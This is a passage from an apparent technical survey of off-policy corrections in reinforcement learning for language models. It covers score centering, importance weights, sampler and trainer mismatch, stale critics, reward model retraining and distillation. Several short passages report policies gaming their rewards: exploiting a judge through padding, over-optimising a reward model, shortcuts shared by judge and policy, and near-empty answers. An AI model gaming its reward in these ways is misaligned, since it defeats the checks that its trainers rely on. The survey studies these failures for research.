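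Ratios above and below 1 can cancel under $K_1$ but not under $K_3$. $K_3$ also gives much more weight to extreme ratios. One token with a ratio of 3 adds 0.90 to the total, about as much as 190 tokens with a ratio of 1.1. With either measure, rejection changes the mix of answers the model learns from. A sum of $K_3$ values grows with length, so a fixed threshold rejects long answers more often than short ones, and a model may learn less from the problems that need the most reasoning.

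### Subtracting the drift

Marek and Ryabinin take a different approach with *score centering*, which uses no ratios. A token's *score* is its gradient term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$. Their method subtracts the average score of the sampler's tokens at the same prefix:

$$\tilde s(y_t) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \sum_v \mu(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v).$$

The subtracted term is the direction of the drift. Because $\tilde s$ averages to zero over the sampler's tokens, the expected reward contributes nothing to the average update, whatever its size, and only the signal remains.

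In the earlier two-token example, where the sampler's probabilities were 0.62 and 0.38, the average push on the first token's logit was 0.02. With score centering, drawing the first token raises that logit by 0.38 and drawing the second lowers it by 0.62, so the average is 0.62 × 0.38 − 0.38 × 0.62 = 0. In terms of logits, the method measures each draw against the sampler's probabilities instead of the trainer's.

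Exact importance weights also bring this average to zero, but they multiply each sampled token's contribution by a number that can be very large. Score centering subtracts a term that depends only on the prefix, so sampling an unlikely token can't inflate that term.

Computing the term exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a batch of 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens each and a vocabulary of 152,000, storing these numbers would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin therefore save only the 128 most likely tokens, $H$. For the rest, they use the trainer's probabilities, multiplied by a factor $\kappa$ so that the total is 1:

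$$\kappa = \frac{1 - \sum_{v \in H}\mu(v)}{1 - \sum_{v \in H}\pi_\theta(v)}.$$

The average score under the trainer's own probabilities is zero, so the sum over the whole vocabulary reduces to a sum over $H$. The loss for one token with advantage $A$ is

$$-A\left(\log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \sum_{v \in H}\big[\mu(v) - \kappa\,\pi_\theta(v)\big]\log \pi_\theta(v)\right),$$

where the optimiser treats the square brackets as constants. At eight bytes per saved token, the batch needs about 34 gigabytes. Saving 32 tokens worked as well as saving the whole distribution in every setting they tried, and runs with 128 took within 1% of the time of the baseline methods. That figure comes from their own sampler; they did not measure the overhead in vLLM or SGLang, the usual inference engines.

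### Score centering under coarse rounding and long delays

Marek and Ryabinin again deliberately increased the mismatch and compared the corrections using the same training recipe, REINFORCE with rewards centred on the group average and one update per batch. The table shows training accuracy in percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, with three levels of rounding in the sampler.

| Sampler | No correction | Masked | Truncated | Score centering |
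|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 58 | similar | similar | similar |
| 8-bit, with a 4-bit key-value cache | collapse | late collapse | 51 | 52 |
| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit integer cache | below 5 | below 5 | 12 | 30 |

With ordinary 8-bit sampling, correction made little difference over 800 updates. With the coarsest sampler, the other methods, including GSPO and DPPO, also ended below 5%. Score centering had four runs and truncated weights had three, but most of the other methods had only one. The answers were at most 1,024 tokens long, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that build up in the prefixes of long answers, which score centering does not correct.

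In experiments with a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, score centering was among the best methods when the sampler used 8-bit integers, with or without importance weights. When the sampler was instead stale, receiving new model weights only every 64 updates, score centering worked better with truncated or masked importance weights than alone.

The reason lies in the signal, which score centering measures on the sampler's tokens. A numerical error changes the sampler's probabilities slightly, so the signal stays about right. A trainer that is 64 updates ahead may prefer quite different tokens, and the sampler's average no longer describes which of them are worth reinforcing. Importance weights partly correct this. The combined method subtracts the average of the weighted scores,

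$$w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \sum_v \mu(v)\,w(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v),$$

which removes whatever drift the limits on the weights have let back in. With exact weights, the sum is already zero and there is nothing left to subtract. Marek and Ryabinin recommend the combination whenever the trainer can move far from the sampler between transfers of weights.

### Objectives for old data

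Other methods assume from the start that the data is old, even to the point of training on a fixed set of answers. The main danger there, as in the offline Countdown runs, is negative advantages. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, treat right and wrong answers differently:

$$w(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the advantage is positive,}\\ \min(W(y),\,1) & \text{if it is negative.}\end{cases}$$

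Once a wrong answer has become 100 times less likely than when it was sampled, its weight is 0.01, so it has little effect on the update. Right answers keep their full weight however old they are, as in supervised fine-tuning. The method can train a model entirely on fixed data, and in experiments on GSM8K and MATH it remained stable without a KL penalty.

The bias comes from the correct answers, because training copies the sampler's preferences among them. With fixed data the copying soon stops, but if the sampler keeps receiving the trainer's weights, it becomes the drift described earlier. This method was among those below 5% in the test with the coarsest sampler, so an objective that works well for old data can work poorly for numerical mismatch.

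*Asymmetric REINFORCE* controls the balance through the baseline. Suppose the fixed data contains two ways to start an answer, A and B. The sampler chose A 60% of the time, with a success rate of 50%, and B 40% of the time, with a success rate of 75%, so the average reward is 0.6. Training with a baseline $b$ settles at probabilities proportional to $\mu(v)(\bar r_v - b)$, where $\mu(v)$ is how often the sampler chose option $v$ and $\bar r_v$ is the success rate after it, as long as these products are positive.

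| Baseline | Weight of A | Weight of B | Final probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 70% |
| 0.6 | −0.06 | +0.06 | approaches 100% |

With the average reward as the baseline, the probability of A keeps falling. This is right if the success rates are accurate, but risky if they come from a few answers. A lower baseline keeps more of the sampler's behaviour but gives up some improvement.

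There is also an argument that group-relative REINFORCE, the core of GRPO, never needed on-policy samples in the first place. Suppose the aim is to maximise reward with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving an old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. By the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the quantity

$$c(y) = R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

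is then the same for every answer to a prompt. One can therefore train the model by taking any group of answers and reducing the squared differences between their values of $c$ and the group mean. At the first update, when $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{old}}$, the gradient of this loss is

$$-2\beta \sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

and a step against it is exactly the group-relative update.

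The condition on $c$ holds for every answer, whichever model wrote it, so the loss needs no importance ratio. On this view, PPO's clip helps mainly by keeping the model close to $\pi_{\text{old}}$, not by correcting the sampling. The squared loss and plain group-relative REINFORCE are equivalent only for the first update. After that, the squared loss reduces the push on an answer as its probability rises, while REINFORCE does not. An algorithm can get this effect by keeping the full squared loss. The sampler still matters because the loss is computed only on answers that the sampler wrote, and a model that satisfies the condition on those answers can violate it on others.

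### Comparing corrections with an exact sampler

A correction can look successful because it prevents a collapse, even if it also slows learning. VeXact, the sampler that matches the trainer exactly, makes it possible to check for both. The VeXact paper trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and compared four corrections with the mismatch-free run:

- Sequence rejection based on $\pi_\theta/\mu$, the ratio between the current trainer and the sampler, gave the lowest reward.
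- Sequence rejection based on the engine ratio, $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$, did better.
- Adding truncated weights to rejection by the engine ratio tracked the mismatch-free run closely, whether the test used $K_1$ or $K_3$. These two versions make up the remaining pair.

The ratio $\pi_\theta/\mu$ reflects both the numerical error between the two engines and how far training has moved the policy, so rejection based on it can discard an answer because the model has learned from it. PPO's clip already limits how far the policy moves. The engine ratio reflects only the numerical error, so it identifies the answers on which the two engines disagree.

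Truncated weights correct PPO's ratio, which has the wrong denominator when the trainer recomputes the old probabilities. Multiplying it by the engine ratio gives $\pi_\theta/\mu$, the correct token weight apart from the cap. Rejection then removes answers in which many moderate errors have added up. Both corrections depend on thresholds, and according to the paper, setting them is largely guesswork without an exact run to calibrate against. The experiment covers one small dense model on mathematics.

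Results on a larger mixture-of-experts model are less encouraging. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B for 300 steps with one update per batch. Without a correction, the run peaked near step 220, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 then fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. Truncated weights delayed the collapse by only 20 steps. A combination of truncated weights, masking, routing replay and score centering avoided the collapse, but Zhu and colleagues tested it for only 100 steps, starting from step 200 of the uncorrected run.

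The corrections also made training slower. Truncated weights lengthened each step by 15–21% because the trainer made an extra forward pass, and the full combination lengthened it by 35–47%. The extra pass may be avoidable with one update per batch, since the training pass already computes the probabilities that the weights need. UniMatch, the system Zhu and colleagues propose, gets exact agreement by replacing order-dependent sums, partly with integer addition. Its steps took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified engines, and accuracy improved throughout the 300 steps. Zhu and colleagues were comparing their own system with alternatives, but if the timing holds elsewhere, correcting numerical mismatch could take more compute than removing it.

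### Plain importance weights at a lag of 64

Once the numerical error is gone, the remaining mismatch may need much less correction. Shen and colleagues describe a training method, REINFORCE Zero, that weights each token by its exact ratio, with no cap, mask or rejection. With matching kernels, it trained stably for 20,000 updates and learned on tool-use tasks at a lag of 64. Shen and colleagues report that importance weighting controls the mismatch from older model weights, which changes smoothly, but that the mismatch from different kernels fluctuates and persists despite the weighting.

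This seems to conflict with the standard finding that raw importance ratios make training unstable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that stale samples produce a few very large weights, so a small number of answers dominate each update. Clipping and masking methods helped at low lag, but none was robust at high lag. Their method, VCPO, remained stable at 128 updates off-policy. It includes a baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted update, which gives answers with large weights more influence on the baseline than a simple average would.

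The two results can both be right. Even at a lag of 64, a low learning rate can keep the ratios near 1. REINFORCE Zero also weights each token separately, so moderate ratios can't multiply into a very large weight for the whole answer. In systems whose kernels differ, some of the extreme ratios attributed to staleness may come from numerical error. Running VCPO's baselines with matching kernels would show how many of them do.

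### Why staleness and numerical error behave differently

The two-token example helps explain why the same correction weights can work for one kind of mismatch and fail for the other. Suppose the sampler has old parameters but no numerical error, and every answer earns a reward of 1. The drift then pulls the trainer back toward its earlier version. If the trainer stops changing, the sampler catches up, their probabilities match and the drift disappears. With a constant numerical error, the probabilities still differ after the trainer stops changing, so the drift never disappears.

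Staleness can destabilize training when the expected advantage is negative, because the drift then pushes the trainer away from its earlier version and further in the direction it was already moving. With a longer lag, each update repeats more of the past movement, so training needs a lower learning rate to stay stable.

PPO's clip suits mismatch caused by delay because it stops updates to tokens whose probabilities have already moved far in the direction of their advantage. In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, PPO and DAPO, a variant with a higher upper clipping limit, remained stable with a 64-update delay but collapsed with the 8-bit integer sampler. A numerical error can push a token's probability ratio past the limit before the policy has changed. Jiang cites a Fireworks training run of GLM-5.2 in which clipping discarded about 45% of the tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20.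 When the sampling and training engines matched exactly, clipping discarded no tokens and training stayed stable.

Measurements by Zhu and colleagues show that it is hard for one limit to handle both numerical error and staleness. For tokens with similar uncertainty, the median numerical difference was 65–96% as large as the median change from one update. In nearly synchronous training, a ratio that combines the two therefore contains almost as much numerical error as learned change. After many updates, the learned change is probably much larger, so the same limit mostly restricts staleness.

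This favours treating engine differences and older model weights separately. Engine differences can be handled by matching kernels where possible, or otherwise by correcting the engine ratio, and older model weights can be handled with clipping or importance weights. Asynchronous systems that install new weights partway through an answer can't always separate the two ratios, because the old probabilities may be missing, as discussed earlier. Score centering has an advantage in these systems because it needs only the probabilities that the sampler recorded.

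Training can stay stable at a long lag, even in a mixture-of-experts model. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to use a Python tool at a lag of about 8 and compared this run with GRPO at a lag of about 1. After 102,400 rollouts each, the run with the longer lag was 6.8 points more accurate. GRPO's accuracy dropped sharply twice before recovering to 60.3% at step 800, while a version of *FlashREINFORCE* with routing replay stayed between 63.7% and 66.8% from update 1,000 to update 1,450. The methods also compute advantages differently, since *FlashREINFORCE* uses a single rollout per prompt instead of a group, so the gain can't be credited to its handling of old samples alone.

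## Dense rewards on changing samples

Importance weights and score centering change how much a sample counts but not its reward. This is enough when the reward comes from a checker, since 408 is the right answer to 17 × 24 whichever version of the model wrote it. Most dense rewards, though, depend on a particular policy. A judge was trained on earlier answers, and a critic predicts how some version of the model will finish. As the model changes, these rewards can become wrong even for correctly weighted samples.

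### Judges that learned from an earlier policy

Suppose a step judge learned from continuations early in training, when the model reached 408 after the slip "minus 62" only 30% of the time. The model has since learned to check its subtraction and now recovers 70% of the time. If the judge still scores the prefix at 0.35, its error is −0.35. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split such errors into two parts. With $\pi_0$ as the policy that generated the labels, $\pi$ as the current policy and $\hat V$ as the judge's score,

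$$\hat V(s) - V^{\pi}(s) = \big(\hat V(s) - V^{\pi_0}(s)\big) + \big(V^{\pi_0}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\big).$$

Here the parts are +0.05 and −0.40. More labels from the old policy can reduce only the +0.05.

Qiao and colleagues measured both parts on problems with images. On familiar problems, the judge's errors centred on zero when the continuations came from the policy that had produced its labels. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations, the judge overrated the prefixes, and more so on unfamiliar problems. Their study was about choosing among answers rather than training. In reinforcement learning, the policy usually improves after the labelling, so the judge will probably underrate prefixes that the policy can now complete correctly. If the policy exploits the judge, as in the padding runs, the judge overrates prefixes instead.

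### Reweighting old labels

New answers may also differ from anything the judge was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) studies this problem for reward models that score whole answers. A reward model that can't match human preferences everywhere fits them best on answers like those in its training data, which come from before reinforcement learning. Once the policy has changed, different reward model weights would fit better, but training on the old answers won't produce them if every answer counts equally, even with unlimited data.

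Their method reuses the old labels. Each one compares a preferred answer $y_w$ with a rejected answer $y_l$, and retraining gives the pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_1$ wrote the answers and $\pi_i$ is the current policy. They train the policy on 100,000 samples, retrain the reward model with new weights, and repeat. At each switch they also reset the critic and make the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty.

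An 8-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labellers and also evaluated the results. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it rated the policy's answer above a reference answer.

| Policy and task | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
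| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

On summarization, training in three stages used as many samples as ordinary PPO, so longer training doesn't explain the gains. It is less clear whether the reweighting does. In an ablation with the smallest model, PPO scored 59.6%, and moving the KL reference alone raised this to 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Weakening the KL penalty alone did not match the full method.

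Whole-answer ratios vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which made the weights almost equal. A pair that has become a billion times less likely still counts 0.98 times as much as before. The ablations used one random seed each, and plain PPO scored 59.6% in one and 64.4% in another, so a one-point gap between the full method and the moved KL reference means little. I read the results as good evidence for retraining in stages with a moving reference, but weak evidence for importance weights on labels.

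### Fresh labels over several rounds

New labels can provide information about answers that the old policy never generated, which reweighting can't. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which the latest policy generated new answers, a 7-billion-parameter model labelled them in place of people, and a new reward model was used to train the next policy. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million.

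After one round, the true score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large divergences. The gap between the learned reward and the true one shrank with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest labels or on a sample of constant size. Averaging the reward models from different rounds also worked less well than pooling their labels, although it came close with the larger reward models.

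Wolf and colleagues found that a better reward model did not reliably repair a policy that had already exploited a worse one. When they continued each round from the latest policy, its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was safest, but it discards what the policy has learned, which wastes a lot of training when runs are long.

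*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated human labelling as effective but expensive and slow. Step labels estimated from continuations need no human labellers, but each refresh repeats part of the generation that made Math-Shepherd's labels compute-intensive. PRIME's continual updates avoid this repeated generation where a checker exists.

Automatically revising the reward can help on tasks without a checker. For writing tasks, *EvoRS* (2026) revises its reward system based on current samples. Signs of reward hacking increased under fixed scoring and under a baseline with changing rubrics, but stayed lower with *EvoRS*. On the role-playing benchmark CoSER, Qwen3-8B scored 64.5 before training, 62.0 after training with a rubric-based baseline and 66.4 with *EvoRS*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a judge and policy that adapt only to each other can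 settle on shared shortcuts.

Some judges don't need updating during a short run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a judge of final answers against the answer key on all 25,600 samples from a training run. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. So a policy doesn't always find a judge's errors quickly, though 100 steps is short and this judge scored only final answers.

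### Critics and old continuations

A critic has the same problem at every token. Suppose a model begins a solution with step A half the time and step B the other half. An older version finished correctly more often after A, but the current version has learned to finish well after B.

| Version that finishes the answer | Success after A | Success after B | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
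| Older | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Current | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Both versions choose A and B equally often, so the importance ratio here is 1 and the update still favours the wrong step. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this *advantage staleness* in *COPC*. It also affects outcome rewards, because the older model generated the endings. A critic trained on even older samples adds a further delay.

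Continuations from the current policy, as in VinePPO, avoid the problem until the system reuses the resulting credits for later updates.

An outdated critic affects one-step credit ($\lambda = 0$) the most. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) bounds the resulting bias in terms of $\lambda$ and the gap between the critic's estimates and the current policy's values.

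According to *Le Critique* (2026), the critic can generally train on older samples than the policy can, and it can reuse each rollout several times until the policy has changed too much. The paper makes this point when describing the design of its software and leaves a systematic study to others.

### Trace corrections

A trace correction reweights the later prediction errors in a rollout so that the critic learns the current policy's values instead of the sampler's. V-trace, from the 2018 system IMPALA, trains the critic toward

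$$v_t = \hat V(s_t) + \sum_{j \ge t} \gamma^{j-t}\Big(\prod_{i=t}^{j-1} \min(\bar c, \rho_i)\Big)\min(\bar\rho, \rho_j)\,\delta_j,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the one-step prediction error used in generalised advantage estimation and $\rho_j$ is the importance ratio. The limit $\bar\rho$ determines which policy's values the critic converges to, as *Align and Filter* (2026) explains. With no limit, it is the current policy. The limit $\bar c$ controls how far later errors carry back.

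Suppose the sampler chooses A and B equally often and the trainer now chooses B 80% of the time. With $\bar\rho = 1$, V-trace gives A a weight proportional to 0.2 and B a weight proportional to 0.5. The critic then learns the values of a policy that chooses B 71% of the time, between the sampler's 50% and the trainer's 80%.

The product can become very small over long text. If $\bar c = 1$, every factor is at most 1. If the factors shrink the product by only 0.5% per token, an error 1,000 tokens later has a weight of about 0.007, and the final reward has little effect on the early tokens.

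COPC drops the product and weights each later error by its own ratio, clipped on both sides:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \sum_{j > t} (\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}\,\text{clip}(\rho_j,\, 1-\epsilon_\ell,\, 1+\epsilon_h)\,\delta_j.$$

If the clip ran from 0.8 to 1.2 in the example, the critic would learn the values of a policy that chooses B 60% of the time. Without the product, the later errors still come from prefixes in the proportions that the sampler generates them. This mismatch matters less as the critic improves, because an accurate critic's weighted errors average zero at every prefix. COPC also drops tokens with extreme ratios from the policy update.

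The table shows average accuracy in percent for a 4-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems with a tool and a 3-billion-parameter model answering search questions.

| Method | Mathematics | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| V-trace | 45.4 | 37.8 |
| AReaL | 48.3 | 41.8 |
| COPC without corrected returns | 48.1 | 40.8 |
| COPC | 50.3 | 44.6 |

Correcting the returns added 2.2 points in mathematics and 3.8 in search. In search, the version without the correction degraded sharply late in training, while the full method stayed stable. In mathematics, COPC reached similar final accuracy at staleness settings from 8 to 64, and each step took about 1% longer than in asynchronous PPO.

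The two corrections interact. When Hu and colleagues loosened the clip on the returns, accuracy rose if the limit on which tokens enter the policy update was strict, but fell if it was loose. Practitioners therefore can't tune the importance weights first and the critic afterwards.

All these runs used $\lambda = 1$, where the critic serves mainly as a baseline. With $\lambda = 0$, $\hat A_t$ reduces to $\delta_t$, and the correction can act only through the critic's training targets. The one-step credit that worked well with the in-context critic has not been tested this way on stale samples.

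### Baselines and the drift term

When sampler and trainer differ, subtracting a baseline changes the expected update. Let $G_t$ be the total reward credited to token $t$ and $b$ a baseline that depends on the prefix. The expected update at that prefix is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[(G_t - b)\,s(y_t)] = \big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[G_t] - b\big)\,\bar s + \text{Cov}_\mu\big(G_t,\, s(y_t)\big),$$

where $\bar s$ is again the average push toward the sampler. Setting $b$ to the exact expected reward from this prefix removes the drift and leaves the signal alone.

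The expectation has to be over the sampler's continuations. A critic with a perfect trace correction predicts the trainer's values, so using it as the baseline leaves a drift of $(V^\mu - V^\pi)\,\bar s$. Exact importance ratios cancel this drift, as they do for any baseline. A trace-corrected critic should therefore be used with importance weights, and an update without weights needs a critic that predicts the sampler's values. With exact ratios, one can also choose the baseline purely to reduce variance, as Huang and colleagues do.

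Positive step rewards make drift worse. In the earlier two-token example, the sampler gave the first token a probability of 0.62 and the trainer gave it 0.60. The push on its logit was 0.02 for an expected reward of 1, and would be 0.01 if half the answers succeeded. Suppose 30 steps remain and a judge gives each of them 0.9. The scores add up to an expected reward of 27, which raises the push to 0.54, even if the choice of token has no effect.

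Subtracting the answer's mean credit from every step doesn't fix this. Credit falls from 27 at the first step to 0.9 at the last, so subtracting the mean leaves about +13 at the start and −13 at the end. The update pulls the trainer toward the sampler early in the answer and pushes it away later. Subtracting 0.9 from each step's score before adding the scores would work here, but only because every step has the same score. Using step averages also brings back the dependence on length described earlier.

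Potential-based shaping with full returns is also no longer neutral. Its credit is $R - \Phi(s_t)$, so the drift becomes $(V^\mu(s_t) - \Phi(s_t))\,\bar s$. At a prefix with an 80% chance of success, a potential of 0.8 removes the drift, while a potential of 5 reverses it and makes it more than five times as strong as it is without shaping.

One-step credit from an accurate critic produces much less drift. Suppose the chance of success is 0.6 if the model picks the first token and 0.7 if it picks the second. The average chance of success is 0.64 under the trainer and 0.638 under the sampler, so the expected credit is −0.002. The resulting push is −0.00004, compared with about 0.013 from an outcome reward with no baseline. A dense reward can nearly remove the drift or multiply it, depending on whether its expected value at each prefix is close to zero.

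These results come from derivations. The closest test is by Marek and Ryabinin, who found that outcome rewards of 1 and 0 were the least stable online, but they did not test an exact value baseline or step rewards. In *Stop Summation*, the runs with summed scores collapsed early. This is consistent with a larger drift, but the incentive to write plans and stop explains it just as well.

### Distillation from stale samples

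The log-ratio reward for a token becomes outdated as the student trains, because the student's probability for the token changes while the teacher's, after a given prefix, stays the same. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.20 when it wrote the answer, and the teacher gives it 0.60. The reward is ln(0.60/0.20), or +1.10. If later updates raise the student's probability to 0.80, a reward fixed at sampling time is still +1.10 and pushes the probability further above the teacher's. A reward computed from the current probability would be ln(0.60/0.80), or −0.29, and would push it back down.

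In *AsyncOPD*, Kang, Galim and colleagues (2026) tested how the age of the samples affects accuracy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter student on mathematics with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and varied the lag from 0 to 128 batches, with four updates per batch. The table shows roughly how many percentage points of accuracy the student lost each time the lag doubled.

| Reward and correction | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
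|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at sampling, importance ratio without clip | 4.0 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Recomputed, with PPO's clip | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Fixed at sampling, with M2PO's limit on the weights | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Recomputed, no clip, 16 sampled tokens per prefix | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Going from no lag to a lag of 128 batches is about seven doublings. Over that range, the fitted drop on AIME 2025 is about 26 points for the first method and less than 2 for the last.

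The last method draws several possible next tokens at each prefix, and the teacher scores all of them. The student doesn't have to continue the extra tokens, so they take little extra compute. With an outcome reward, each one would need a full answer before it could be scored. Four samples clearly helped, and going to 64 changed accuracy little. At a lag of 128, using 64 samples reduced the variance of the correction over whole answers to about 11% of its one-sample level.

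Saving teacher scores for only the student's most likely tokens works poorly with old samples, because the student may since have come to favour a token outside the saved list, and reweighting can't supply the missing score. Forward KL mostly avoids this problem because it weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. It was less accurate with fresh samples, but its accuracy fell less as the samples aged, and it eventually did better than the PPO-style version of reverse KL.

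Each run lasted 200 batches. Runs with a lag of 128, among the longest tested, began by generating 128 batches from the untrained student. They therefore learned from a fixed set of answers for nearly two thirds of training, which left little time for feedback between the sampler and trainer to build up. Also, none of the corrections changes which prefixes the old student visited.

Kang and colleagues' complete asynchronous system used a queue depth of only four batches. It trained 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as the synchronous version, with comparable accuracy. For example, when the teacher scored 64 tokens per prefix, the 4-billion-parameter base student reached 25.0% on AIME 2024 with both versions.

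They varied staleness with a teacher's dense rewards, and Hu and colleagues varied it while training on final answers. None of the experiments described so far varied both reward density and staleness. The two papers' tolerances for staleness aren't directly comparable because their tasks, algorithms and definitions of lag differ. An experiment that varied both factors would train the same model with outcome rewards, step scores and one-step credit, each at several lags, using matching engines so that numerical mismatch doesn't distort the results.

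### Loss of variety

Training on a model's own samples narrows its output even when the rewards are right. Suppose a model has three ways to answer a question, two of them correct. The expected update to the logit of option $v$ is $\pi(v)\,(r_v - \bar r)$, where $r_v$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the current average. The update therefore raises the logit of a correct answer less if the model rarely writes it than if it writes it often. The table shows the effect of this update with a learning rate of 1.

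| Option | Reward | Probability before | After ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40% | 86% |
| B | 1 | 10% | 7% |
| C | 0 | 50% | 7% |

The success rate rises from 50% to 93%, but B becomes less likely even though it is always right. Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, falls from 0.94 to 0.50 nats.

The loss shows up when a model gets many attempts at a problem. If it has a 2% chance of success per attempt, it has a 73% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. If narrowing reduces the chance per attempt to 0.1%, this falls to 6%. Raising the chance per attempt on an easier problem from 50% to 90% greatly improves single-attempt accuracy, but barely changes the chance of solving it within 64 attempts, which was already close to 100%. Average accuracy can therefore improve while the model solves fewer problems within 64 attempts.

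Drift can narrow the output further even when the reward doesn't contribute, as in the two-token example with a constant mismatch. Consistent with this, token entropy fell when Dong and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Truncated importance weights slowed the fall and improved validation accuracy. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of their continued policies in later rounds partly to falling entropy, because a policy whose outputs vary little has few alternatives to learn from.

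Dense rewards could make a model's samples either more or less varied. A judge that prefers one style of step pushes the samples further toward sameness, and the near-empty answers in *Stop Summation* are an extreme case. Distillation partly protects against this because its reward turns negative once the student uses a token more often than the teacher does. In the example, a teacher that used A and B equally often would restore B, but a teacher with little variety would pass on its lack of variety.

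The most direct evidence for dense rewards still comes from Setlur and colleagues, whose smaller model did better over many attempts when trained on progress rewards than when trained on outcome rewards, but their experiment did not vary staleness. In the tests of COPC on mathematics and of *AsyncOPD*, the researchers sampled 32 answers per problem from models trained on stale data, but they reported average accuracy, which can't show whether the models solved fewer distinct problems.
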